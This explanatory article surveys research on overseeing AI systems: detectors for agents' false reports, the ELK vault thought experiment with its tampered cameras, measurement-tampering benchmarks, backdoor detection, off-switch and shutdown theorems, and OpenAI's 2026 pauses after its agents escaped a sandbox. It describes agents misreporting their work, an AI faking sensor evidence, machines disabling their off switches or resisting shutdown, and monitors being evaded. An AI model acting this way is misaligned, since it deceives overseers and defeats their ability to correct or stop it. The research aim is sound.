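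The verifier shares none of the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive report cannot sway it. It also requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, so the agent cannot take credit for something that was already true. In an automated test on 36 tasks, TaskVM satisfied more of the user's conditions than agents that worked from a plan, but used more computing.

A verifier checks only the items somebody listed, and only against what the screen shows, so it would miss a flight booking that nobody listed. In the "deployed and healthy" case, a fresh screenshot of the health check would have misled the verifier too, because the page did show a healthy service. The user would have had to specify that the new version must be running. A verifier may also misread a screen the same way the agent does if both rely on the same model.

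### Reading the model's internal state before it reports

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. Fayyazi and colleagues used the activations from just before an agent writes its report to predict whether the report will be false:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers chose w and b using earlier episodes in which they knew which reports were false, then tested the formula on new episodes. The agent does not write its activations the way it writes a report, so they may contain information missing from the report.

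In the main test, the score reached an AUROC of 0.745, which is clearly better than guessing but too weak to rely on alone. If the scores for true and false reports follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of true reports catches only about 36% of false ones. A true report would then be about 1.4 times as likely as a false one to pass without an alarm (0.90 / 0.64). The same ratio for FaithDetector was 7.5, measured on a different set of reports.

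Reading the text often worked as well as reading the activations, or better. Across all conditions, a classifier trained on what the agent had seen and written scored 0.79, and the activations scored 0.72. The activations helped most when the researchers told agents to keep permissions out of their written reasoning. In that condition, the activations scored 0.81, the trained text classifier scored 0.78, and a model that monitored the reasoning scored 0.65.

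The method did much better at predicting the unauthorized action itself, with an AUROC of 0.94 just before the agent acted, so a system can stop the action instead of catching the false report later. One version adjusts the model's activations the first time it detects a likely violation, then holds any later suspicious action until an approver rules on it. Across three models, the share of test cases that ended in a misreported violation fell from 9.6% to 1.1%. However, the approver was a program that applied the correct rule, and a busy person would make mistakes.

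Activations can reveal only what the model represents, including its errors. When attackers planted instructions that appeared to come from the user, the original detector did not flag them, because the agents treated them as genuine. It would probably also miss a claim like the one about Replit's rollback if the agent had guessed wrong. A log or a test of the result can catch a false claim whether or not the agent believes it. Fayyazi and colleagues did not test agents trained to evade the detector. Customers who rent a closed model usually cannot see its activations.

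### What people catch, and how long it takes

In the SWE-chat sessions, people caught false reports when they noticed inconsistencies. One user asked how a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14. The agent had added four, so the correct total was 10. Other users ran the software and found it still broken.

Yang and colleagues traced what happened after such challenges in 286 cases. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32. These figures exclude the time the person spent reading, thinking and typing, so the person may have spent considerably longer. But some of the time went into finishing work that was needed anyway.

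It is harder to tell how many false reports people miss. The cases came from an earlier survey by Tang and colleagues, which covered 20,574 coding sessions and identified misreports through developers' objections. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of its entries on inaccurate self-reporting. If those are all the survey's entries of that kind, developers objected to misreports in at most 6% of sessions, whereas 37% of the sampled reports contained an unfaithful claim. This suggests that most unfaithful claims go unchallenged, but the comparison is rough because the samples differ, many of the errors were minor, and a developer may fix a problem without complaining.

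Better interfaces might help, but the evidence so far is mostly about how people feel. In the TaskVM study, 37 participants used both TaskVM and a chat interface while the system replayed the same agent actions in each. TaskVM increased their trust and their sense of control over recovery. Since the agent's actions were identical, the interface must have caused the change. But higher trust does not mean people catch more errors, and it could even lead them to check less.

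The same paper describes an evaluation of Plover, an earlier system that lets users edit an agent's plan. One of Plover's designers stepped in on 26 failed tasks and improved 23 of them. This result shows how much an expert can repair once a failure is known, and Plover's developers present it as an upper limit. To measure how well ordinary supervisors notice failures, researchers could mix known false reports with true ones, then record how many reports the supervisors challenge and how long they take. Flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s used a similar method with engine malfunctions.

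## The diamond in the vault and the AI that knows more than the cameras show

Users who caught a coding agent's false report could check it by opening the pull request or running the software. Such checks are much less useful if the AI can also change what people see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents this problem as a thought experiment. It was written for the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of making advanced AI safe.

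An AI guards a diamond in a vault whose locks, sensors and machinery are too complicated for people to operate. It considers many plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted video people rate highly. Some of these plans keep thieves out, but others let the diamond be stolen and leave a fake on the pedestal or a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The AI could pick such a plan without aiming to deceive anyone, because people rate a convincing fake as highly as the real diamond. The AI's actions can change what the camera shows, so the camera is not an independent check.

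### The predictor and the reporter

The AI's predictor takes in recent camera footage and a possible plan, and forecasts the video that the plan would lead to. If the plan puts a picture in front of the lens, the predictor has to take the picture into account to get the video right. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering, even though nobody could tell from the video. Researchers call this latent knowledge, and getting an AI to report it is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

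Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the trick worked. People would train the reporter on cases simple enough to label with confidence and hope it also answered honestly in harder ones.

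At least two very different reporters could pass this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers from that. A human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The table gives each reporter's answer to the question about the pedestal.

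| What happens | What the camera shows | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a crooked photograph | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames | What looks like the diamond | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |

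People judge the first three cases correctly, so both reporters score three out of three and training doesn't favor either. Adding the perfect fake to the training data would make this worse, because people label it incorrectly. The simulator would then score four out of four and the honest translator only three.

An operator who has already studied the video learns nothing new from the simulator's answer, because the answer reflects only what the camera shows.

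Christiano and colleagues claimed only that they could not rule out training producing the simulator. They judged each proposed remedy by its worst case, rejecting it if they could describe any plausible situation in which the AI would give a plainly wrong answer despite knowing better. Their counterexamples therefore show that a remedy could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano put the chance that some solution works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

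### More sensors and hidden sensors

Installing more cameras helps only while fewer than half of them are corrupted, but the vault's AI searches for plans that look good on every sensor people consult. Christiano and colleagues favor having many sensors but object to relying on them, since people would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

A hidden camera, which the AI's training data never mentions, is a better idea. The people labeling the videos could use it to spot tricks that fool the known camera. But their labels would then depend on the hidden camera, and a capable AI might infer from the labels that the camera exists. The reporter could then learn to simulate a person who sees the footage from both cameras.

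Developers could avoid this by keeping the hidden camera out of training and using it only to test the finished system. That would be a good test the first time. But if they changed the training whenever the system failed, they would gradually select for systems that pass, including any that fool both cameras.

### AI help for the human judge

One way to label harder cases is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks them, and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, so training now favors the translator.

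The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. It also passes the new training, but still misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

AI assistants could help people learn that physics. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest. But learning to predict something may still take much less computing than learning to explain it. For example, training a program to predict how proteins fold may take far less computing than training one that can also teach people why proteins fold that way. The vault's AI could then keep using physics that its judges haven't had time to learn.

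This objection depends on the demanding requirement that a solution cost little more than training the AI without it. A careful developer could accept a much higher cost, or use only AIs whose work people can follow with help, but neither choice would restrain a competitor who skipped the expense.

### Penalties on complicated reporters

If the two reporters give the same answers in training, developers could choose between them by how they work. A simple version adds a penalty for complexity:

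total = training error + λ × size of the reporter

Here λ sets the weight of the size penalty. Both reporters have the same training error, so the penalty favors the smaller one. The translator seems likely to be smaller because it needs only a kind of dictionary, whereas the simulator needs a model of how a person reasons.

But a larger predictor may need a longer translator. Suppose a simulator of human reasoning takes 1,000 units to describe, and a translator for a modest predictor takes 200. The penalty on description length selects the translator. If a much larger predictor represents the room as individual atoms, a translator that can find the diamond among them might take 5,000 units. The simulator still takes 1,000, so the same penalty now selects the simulator.

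Penalizing computing time is more promising. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so the translator can look up the answer, while the simulator has to reproduce the human's reasoning from scratch. The penalty fails if that reasoning takes little computation. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones and thought a cleverly chosen set of training cases might overcome it.

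Another proposal was to penalize reporters that wait for the finished video, since a reporter that translates the predictor's computation could answer as soon as the predictor had worked out where the diamond was. A counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that the theft will happen. A reporter under pressure to answer early could say at that moment that the diamond is safe.

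In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It paid out $274,000 and gave the main prizes to proposals that survived every counterexample it had listed by then.

One winning idea was to penalize a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of a camera that records 30 frames a second. If putting up the screen takes a sixteenth of a second, the video shows it moving. If it takes a thirty-second of a second, the movement can fit between two frames. The thefts are nearly identical, and the translator reports both, but the simulator's answer to whether the diamond is still there switches from "no" to "yes".

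To apply the penalty, however, developers need to measure how much the world has changed, and the natural measure is the change in the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores facts in something like sentences, inserting the equivalent of "not" changes its state only slightly, even though it represents a large change in the world. The honest translator's answer would also change a lot, so the developers would penalize it.

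### A normal picture for an abnormal reason

Another approach does not use a reporter. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes starting with cases where people are sure that nobody tampered with anything, and finding out why the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond in those cases. The normal reason is that the diamond stays in place and reflects light. A detector would then check whether the same reason explains the forecast for each new plan.

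If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but now because the thief built something that reflects light the same way. The detector would raise an alarm without having to recognize fakes or even represent the idea of theft. It should also catch tampering by methods nobody has thought of.

The same generality could cause false alarms. Suppose a fire breaks out for the first time, and the AI moves the diamond into a fireproof box and puts it back afterward. The final picture is normal for a new reason, which could trigger the detector even though nothing is wrong. Stopping the AI in such cases could endanger the diamond.

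The larger problem is that nobody has defined "reason" precisely enough for a computer to check. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes in a personal overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work is "mostly on the back burner". The center now concentrates on using a model's internal structure to estimate how often it will behave catastrophically, without waiting for examples of such behavior.

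### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) defines the problem precisely using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams represent facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its rewards as points joined by arrows. An arrow from one fact to another means the first influences the second. An arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

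In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine influences the measurements, but the developers have no direct record of it. They cannot base a reward on something they do not observe, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. In the vault example, the diamond's real position takes the place of sunshine in the diagram.

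An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if the agent considers it at least as probable as any other:

P(Y = answer | observations) ≥ P(Y = any other value | observations)

Y is the fact in question, and the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. If a soccer referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their mistakes, the referee is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that the difference between honesty and truthfulness disappears for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train honesty.

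The reward comes from an evaluator, who may be wrong. If the agent can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes in training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward repeats those mistakes. The perfect fake in the table is an example, where the human's wrong label favored the simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent cannot predict them.

The impossibility theorem covers the more favorable case of an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It states that no training method based only on feedback about behavior is guaranteed to produce an honest agent. The proof compares two goals an agent might acquire: giving the answer most likely to be true, and giving the answer the evaluator believes.

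1. In training, the evaluator is always right, so both goals lead to the same answers.
2. An agent that pursues agreement with the evaluator therefore earns the highest possible reward, and nothing in its behavior gives the training method a reason to reject it.
3. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong.
4. There the agent gives the evaluator's answer, although its own model of the world indicates a different one.

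The proof assumes that, for all the developers know, the training method could produce any of the agents that perform equally well in training. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, but the theorem is still useful because it shows what a solution would have to change.

As one possible solution, Friedl and colleagues suggest getting some of the feedback from interpretability methods, which analyze a model's internal workings. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded informally that behavior was not enough, so they turned to penalties on how the reporter computes its answers. The title of Friedl and colleagues' paper is therefore broader than its result, which does not apply to those penalties or to the search for abnormal reasons.

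The theorem also gives no probabilities. It is consistent with a method that produces an honest agent in 999 out of 1,000 training runs. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, and they may favor honest ones. But developers would find it hard to measure how often a method produces an honest agent, because they cannot grade the answers that matter.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same set of facts. An advanced AI might not represent anything that corresponds neatly to "the diamond", which would make it harder even to define an honest answer.

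### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

Researchers can get around the grading problem by building artificial cases where they know the truth but keep it from the training method. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets of such cases. Each contains trusted examples, in which all the measurements match the truth, and untrusted ones, in which some successes are fake. A detector has to tell real successes from fake ones when every measurement looks good.

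In the dataset modeled on the vault, each example is a short computer program. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond, and three measurements check its shine, its hardness and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one fake success, the program alters the vault so that it always returns a diamond's shine and name, then replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard.

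Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements before looking for tampering. The table gives the models' AUROC on these predictions (guessing scores 0.5), followed by how well the detection methods worked.

| Dataset | Measurements | Truth to recover | AUROC for predicting the measurements | Detection of fake successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Shine, hardness, printed name | Is the diamond in the vault? | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
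| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | Did the AI make the money? | 0.91 | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Did the original meet a certain condition? | 0.75 | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Program correctness | Results of test cases | Is the program correct? | 0.80 | The baselines did better than the new methods |

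The ceiling is the score of a model trained on the true answers, which a real developer would not have. Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close the methods came to this ceiling on the diamond dataset.

The simplest baseline was to train a model only on the trusted examples and hope that it would generalize. On the stories, some baselines did worse than guessing because they learned a feature whose correlation with the correct answer reversed outside the trusted set.

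The most consistent of the new methods used evidence of failed tampering. If the hardness check passes and the shine check fails, somebody may have tampered with only the hardness check. The method trained a probe to recognize such inconsistent cases from the model's internal state, then applied it to cases in which all the measurements agreed. It worked best on the stories and the text properties. The method relies on successful tampering resembling failed tampering inside the model, and it needs examples of failed attempts to train on. A real thief who attacked some of the cameras would also leave inconsistent readings, even if the AI had done nothing wrong.

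These benchmarks are now old, and the models were small even for 2023, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers also wrote the tampering into the examples themselves instead of letting an AI invent it. The results show that a model's internal state can contain usable evidence of tampering, but they don't show how well the methods would work against an AI searching for ways to get past them.

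### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether detectors could tell when a model was answering for an abnormal reason. They trained two small language models to answer correctly when the question contained certain names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others, such as Bob. The detectors learned what the models' internal activity looked like on easy questions with correct answers, then had to flag answers that followed the faulty rule on harder questions with unfamiliar names.

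One detector measured how far the activity was from its usual average, allowing for its normal spread, much as the chi-squared test does with sensor readings. The best detector, which also used unlabeled examples of the harder questions, reached an average AUROC of 0.936 on one of the models. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of normal answers would catch about 81% of abnormal ones. In the odds formula, the absence of an alarm would then multiply the odds that an answer is normal by about 4.7 (0.90 / 0.19).

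Results varied widely around that average, and no detector worked for every model and task. For Llama 3.1, average scores outside arithmetic were all below 0.8 and often close to chance.

Earlier versions of the test were also too easy. They used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the scores of the detector they checked fell or stayed the same on all but one task, and many fell sharply. A detector with a high score may therefore have found a side effect of how the researchers built the test.

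*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports much better results on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Its method does not depend on patterns in the model's activations. It achieved near-perfect AUROC on three kinds of backdoor, including one in a model trained to make its activations look normal, which defeats many other detectors. This is good evidence that what is hidden from one kind of inspection can still be detected by another. But a planted trigger is a much more clearly defined target than a camera trick. The Alignment Research Center recommended backdoors as a first test for that reason, but warned that they were more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately wanted to draw.

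Other researchers look for the truth directly in a model's activations. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Mallen and Belrose showed that simple probes could recover correct answers from models trained to give wrong ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that such probes generalize reasonably well to new kinds of questions after limited training.

Probes also have the problem of the two reporters, because people usually train them on human labels. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that these labels record what people know about the world, which may differ from what the model represents. A probe could learn to detect "people believe this" instead of "this is true", and both would fit the labels equally well wherever people are right. Some methods use no labels and search for answers that are consistent with one another. But answers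 can be consistent for reasons besides being true, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) lists prominent features other than truth among the difficulties.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead changes the training by giving the model information about how good the oversight is, across a range from poor to good. Once the model is in use, developers ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. If the model extends the pattern as they hope, its answers could go beyond what any real evaluator can check. But a model that had only learned to imitate the best evaluator in its training would look the same until it faced a question that this evaluator would get wrong. To tell the two apart, researchers would need questions whose answers they know for certain but which would fool every evaluator used in training.

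## The off-switch game and a machine that sees more than its operator

People who suspect that the vault's AI is misleading them could switch it off, provided the AI has left the switch working. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to interfere with its switch, even if it has no survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

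Russell and other researchers looked for conditions that would give a machine a reason to leave the switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents their model. In this kind of model, a machine "prefers" the option with the highest expected value, and the word doesn't imply that the machine has feelings.

### Why a machine might leave its switch alone

The machine is considering an action that may help or harm its operator. It aims to do whatever is best for the operator but is unsure what that is. It has three options:

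- act at once and bypass the operator, for example by disabling the switch
- switch itself off
- defer, which means proposing the action and letting the operator either allow it or switch the machine off

Let U be the action's value to the operator, and let switching off be worth 0. The operator knows U, but the machine knows only how likely each value is. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average value of U. If the machine defers, the operator allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as large as both U and 0, so the same holds for the averages:

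E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose U is +10 with 60% probability and −10 with 40% probability. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, while deferring yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the average harm the operator prevents. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine considers both a good and a bad outcome possible.

The argument works only because the operator's decision depends on U. If a coin toss determined whether the action went ahead, deferring would yield 1, and the machine would do better to bypass the coin.

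### Fallible operators and confident machines

Real operators make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The table keeps the values of +10 and −10 but varies the machine's confidence that the action is good.

| Machine's confidence | Acting yields | Deferring to a perfect operator yields | Operator's error rate at which deferring stops being better |
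|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With these stakes, deferring is better only if the operator is less likely to be wrong than the machine's best guess. A very confident machine therefore has little reason to defer, even if its confidence is mistaken. At 99% confidence, a delay that reduced the payoff by more than 0.1 would also make it act alone.

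Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excessive uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the operator is fallible, the machine must be uncertain to keep its switch working, though uncertainty alone may not be enough.

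The original game also assumes that the machine can learn about U only from the operator's decision. If the machine had another source, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### When each side sees something different

Now suppose the machine can see U and the operator cannot. If the machine always defers, the operator knows only the averages and allows every action, which yields 2. If the machine decides alone, it acts when U is positive and switches itself off when U is negative, which yields 6. It could still ask permission for the good actions without lowering this yield, but the operator would be approving them without seeing U.

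More often, each side knows something the other does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) analyze such cases in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* under otherwise favorable assumptions, in which the machine has exactly the operator's goals and the operator reasons perfectly.

In one of their examples, an operator wants to delete some files. The operator knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

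| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, an operator with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and refuses. An operator with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and approves. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The machine does better if it asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the best possible in this game. The operator can now infer from a request that the code is modern, so an operator with version 1.0 can refuse it without losing the +3 from legacy code.

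This machine sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which a fully informed operator would have stopped. It also looks just like a machine that bypasses its operator because its goals are wrong, so the operator can't check its goals from its behavior in that one case and would have to trust them.

If the machine honestly reported the code type, the operator could approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the machine could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the machine can tell the operator everything it observes, always deferring is among the best policies. This requires honest reporting, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee for the vault's AI.

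### How a little communication can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues prove that when communication is partial, giving the machine one more possible message can make it defer less. The example below adapts their proof. A maintenance robot sees which of three faults has occurred, and the operator knows which of four modes the plant is in. All 12 combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of an immediate repair for each.

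| Plant mode | Fault A | Fault B | Fault C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

If the robot can only ask "May I?", its best policy is to ask every time. The operator approves only in mode 4, and the average value is 60 / 12 = 5. Repairing fault C without asking would lower the average to 59 / 12.

If the robot can show a red or a blue light when it asks, it uses red for fault A and blue for fault B, because mistakes about those faults cause the largest losses. Asking about fault C would mean reusing one of the lights. If blue could mean B or C, an operator in mode 3 would refuse because of the risk of B, and would lose the +3 from repairing C. An operator in mode 1 would also refuse, but that would avoid a loss of only 2. The robot therefore does best by repairing C without asking, which gives an average of 79 /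 12, or about 6.6, compared with 78 / 12 if it always asked. With a third light, asking every time is best again, and the average rises to 83 / 12.

In Garber and colleagues' proof, almost every fault that occurs can be the one without its own light. In that case, a single extra message can change a machine that always asks its operator into one that almost never does.

Giving the operator more information can have a similar effect. In another version of the file example, when the operator can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine always asks. If the operator can see the full number, the machine's best policy is to run one type of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to about 1.33. Extra information makes new combinations of decisions possible, and the best of these may involve less asking.

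These results hold even if the operator infers nothing from a request. Giving such an operator more information can even make the joint result worse, so a machine that shares the operator's goals could have a reason to keep the operator less informed.

The examples prove that such effects are possible, and Garber and colleagues leave open how common they are outside constructed games. Still, a company that adds a status light or dashboard should check whether its machine defers to its operator as often as before.

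### Misheard answers and imperfect reasoning

A machine may also misunderstand its operator. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, that considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if Rob understands her perfectly.

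If Rob has a probability e of mistaking Alice's "yes" for "no" or her "no" for "yes", asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so he does better to book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. Asking Alice to repeat herself would fix most random errors, but it would do little for a machine that consistently misreads what people want, because it would misread the second answer the same way.

Neth's other objection is that the off-switch result assumes the machine maximizes expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case can favor avoiding information, because evidence may be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, and in some situations even a small chance of updating wrongly makes it rational to refuse free information.

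This shows that deference can fail, not that it usually will. Neth also assumes, only for the sake of argument, that it makes sense to describe AI systems in these terms. If it doesn't, the proof of deference doesn't apply to them, and neither does the simple argument that a machine will protect its off switch so that it can fetch the coffee.

### What safe interruptibility guarantees

A machine that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about its operator. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time. When it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, and the robot earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns it 0.5 on average, less than it earns for sorting, so it learns to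 stay inside, although its designers wanted the boxes brought in.

Orseau and Armstrong propose keeping the interruptions from affecting what the robot learns. Q-learning, a common method, already does this, because it rates each action as if the best available action will follow, whatever the robot is then forced to do. Sarsa, a related method, learns from the action that actually follows, even a forced one. They correct Sarsa by replacing the forced action in its learning with one the robot would have chosen itself.

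A safely interruptible machine eventually learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. Orseau and Armstrong prove this only in the limit of endless learning. They also require the stop to fail sometimes during learning, so that the machine can explore enough. Under one of their schedules, the chance that a stop signal takes effect at time step t is 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, a stop signal would still fail about one time in 14 after a million steps, which would be unacceptable for a factory's emergency stop.

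The guarantee does not cover every learning method. Policy-gradient methods adjust a machine's behavior directly toward higher reward. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments, they are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple change can sometimes make them so. Orseau and Armstrong extended their proof to an idealized machine that can learn any computable, deterministic environment, so great capability does not rule out safe interruptibility. But as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, the result is about particular algorithms and does not carry over to whatever machine a company deploys.

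### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers machines that can leave their shutdown button alone, try to prevent somebody from pressing it, or try to cause a press. He proves three theorems, which say roughly the following:

1. A machine that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the opposite will try to cause a press.
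2. A machine that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. A machine patient enough to be useful will accept costs now to influence the button later, and a more patient machine will accept higher costs.

Suppose running is worth 10 to a machine and being shut down is worth 0, and that tampering with the off switch cuts the chance of it being pressed from 50% to 10%. Tampering raises the expected value from 5 to 9, so the machine would accept a loss of up to 4 to do it. A machine that valued later results only half as much would accept a loss of up to 2.

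The theorems assume conditions that sound harmless, for example, that a preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. They show that a designer who wants to rule out tampering must build a machine that violates at least one of these conditions. They do not predict that every machine will resist.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this setup leaves out the operator's request. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, so a machine that preferred to keep running may now prefer to stop. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The objection is persuasive when the operator knows something the machine does not, but much weaker when the machine sees more than the operator, because a machine with good evidence that an alarm is false has a reason to discount the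 request.

One proposal is to train machines to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, which removes the motive for delaying a shutdown. Thorstad describes experiments in simple grid worlds where this training came close to its targets. However, the trained machines chose at random between short and long runs, even when a longer run would have achieved far more. He considers that a large sacrifice to guard against a danger nobody has yet established. It may be justified for a machine that could do great harm, but not for one whose operator can simply unplug it.

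Some AI models have resisted shutdown in contrived tests, but Thorstad considers this weak evidence of what they would do if a catastrophe were at stake. Perez says engineers have made real progress on the problem of systems that resist being stopped, but that there is no robust solution yet. That is a good reason to place stops outside the model, where they do not depend on its preferences.

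## Stop orders for AI models in laboratories and in law

Stopping an AI model from the outside does not undo what the model has already started, and several organizations may have to act before the activity ends.

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy spare parts. By the time someone notices that it is ordering the wrong parts, the agent has sent 40 orders, overwritten part of the stock database and scheduled a program that will send more orders at midnight. Someone now has to stop the agent, cancel the scheduled program, cancel the orders already sent and restore the database.

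| Step | Who can take it | What remains afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model's output | The company that runs the model | The agent's passwords and the midnight program still work |
| Revoke the agent's access | The manufacturer, and any supplier that gave the agent an account | The 40 orders stand |
| Cancel the tasks already sent | Each supplier | Some parts have shipped, and the stock records are wrong |
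| Repair the effects | Whoever has the backups or can take the parts back | Losses that nobody can reverse |

The first step may take seconds and the last may take weeks. If the manufacturer takes only the first, the agent shows no activity and the problem seems to be over until midnight.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects share responsibility for managing agents, and that none of them alone can make an agent safe. Some of their other principles would make an agent easier to interrupt. Least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task requires, leaves fewer permissions to revoke. With traceable identity, a supplier could find out whose agent had sent an order and whom to call.

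Even the first step may be impossible with an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the model can run it. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Withdrawing a closed model may therefore keep its capabilities out of reach for less than a year.

### What OpenAI paused in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI then paused several kinds of work. It described the first pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18 and discussed the subject again in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

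| What OpenAI paused | How long | What it did or required before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet | From July, ending job by job | A check that each job could safely resume |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
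| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | More evidence of alignment, from smaller runs |
| Many jobs involving Astra, an unreleased model | Still paused on August 18 | A move to more secure environments |
| All training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Proof that a security gap was closed, and further attack tests |

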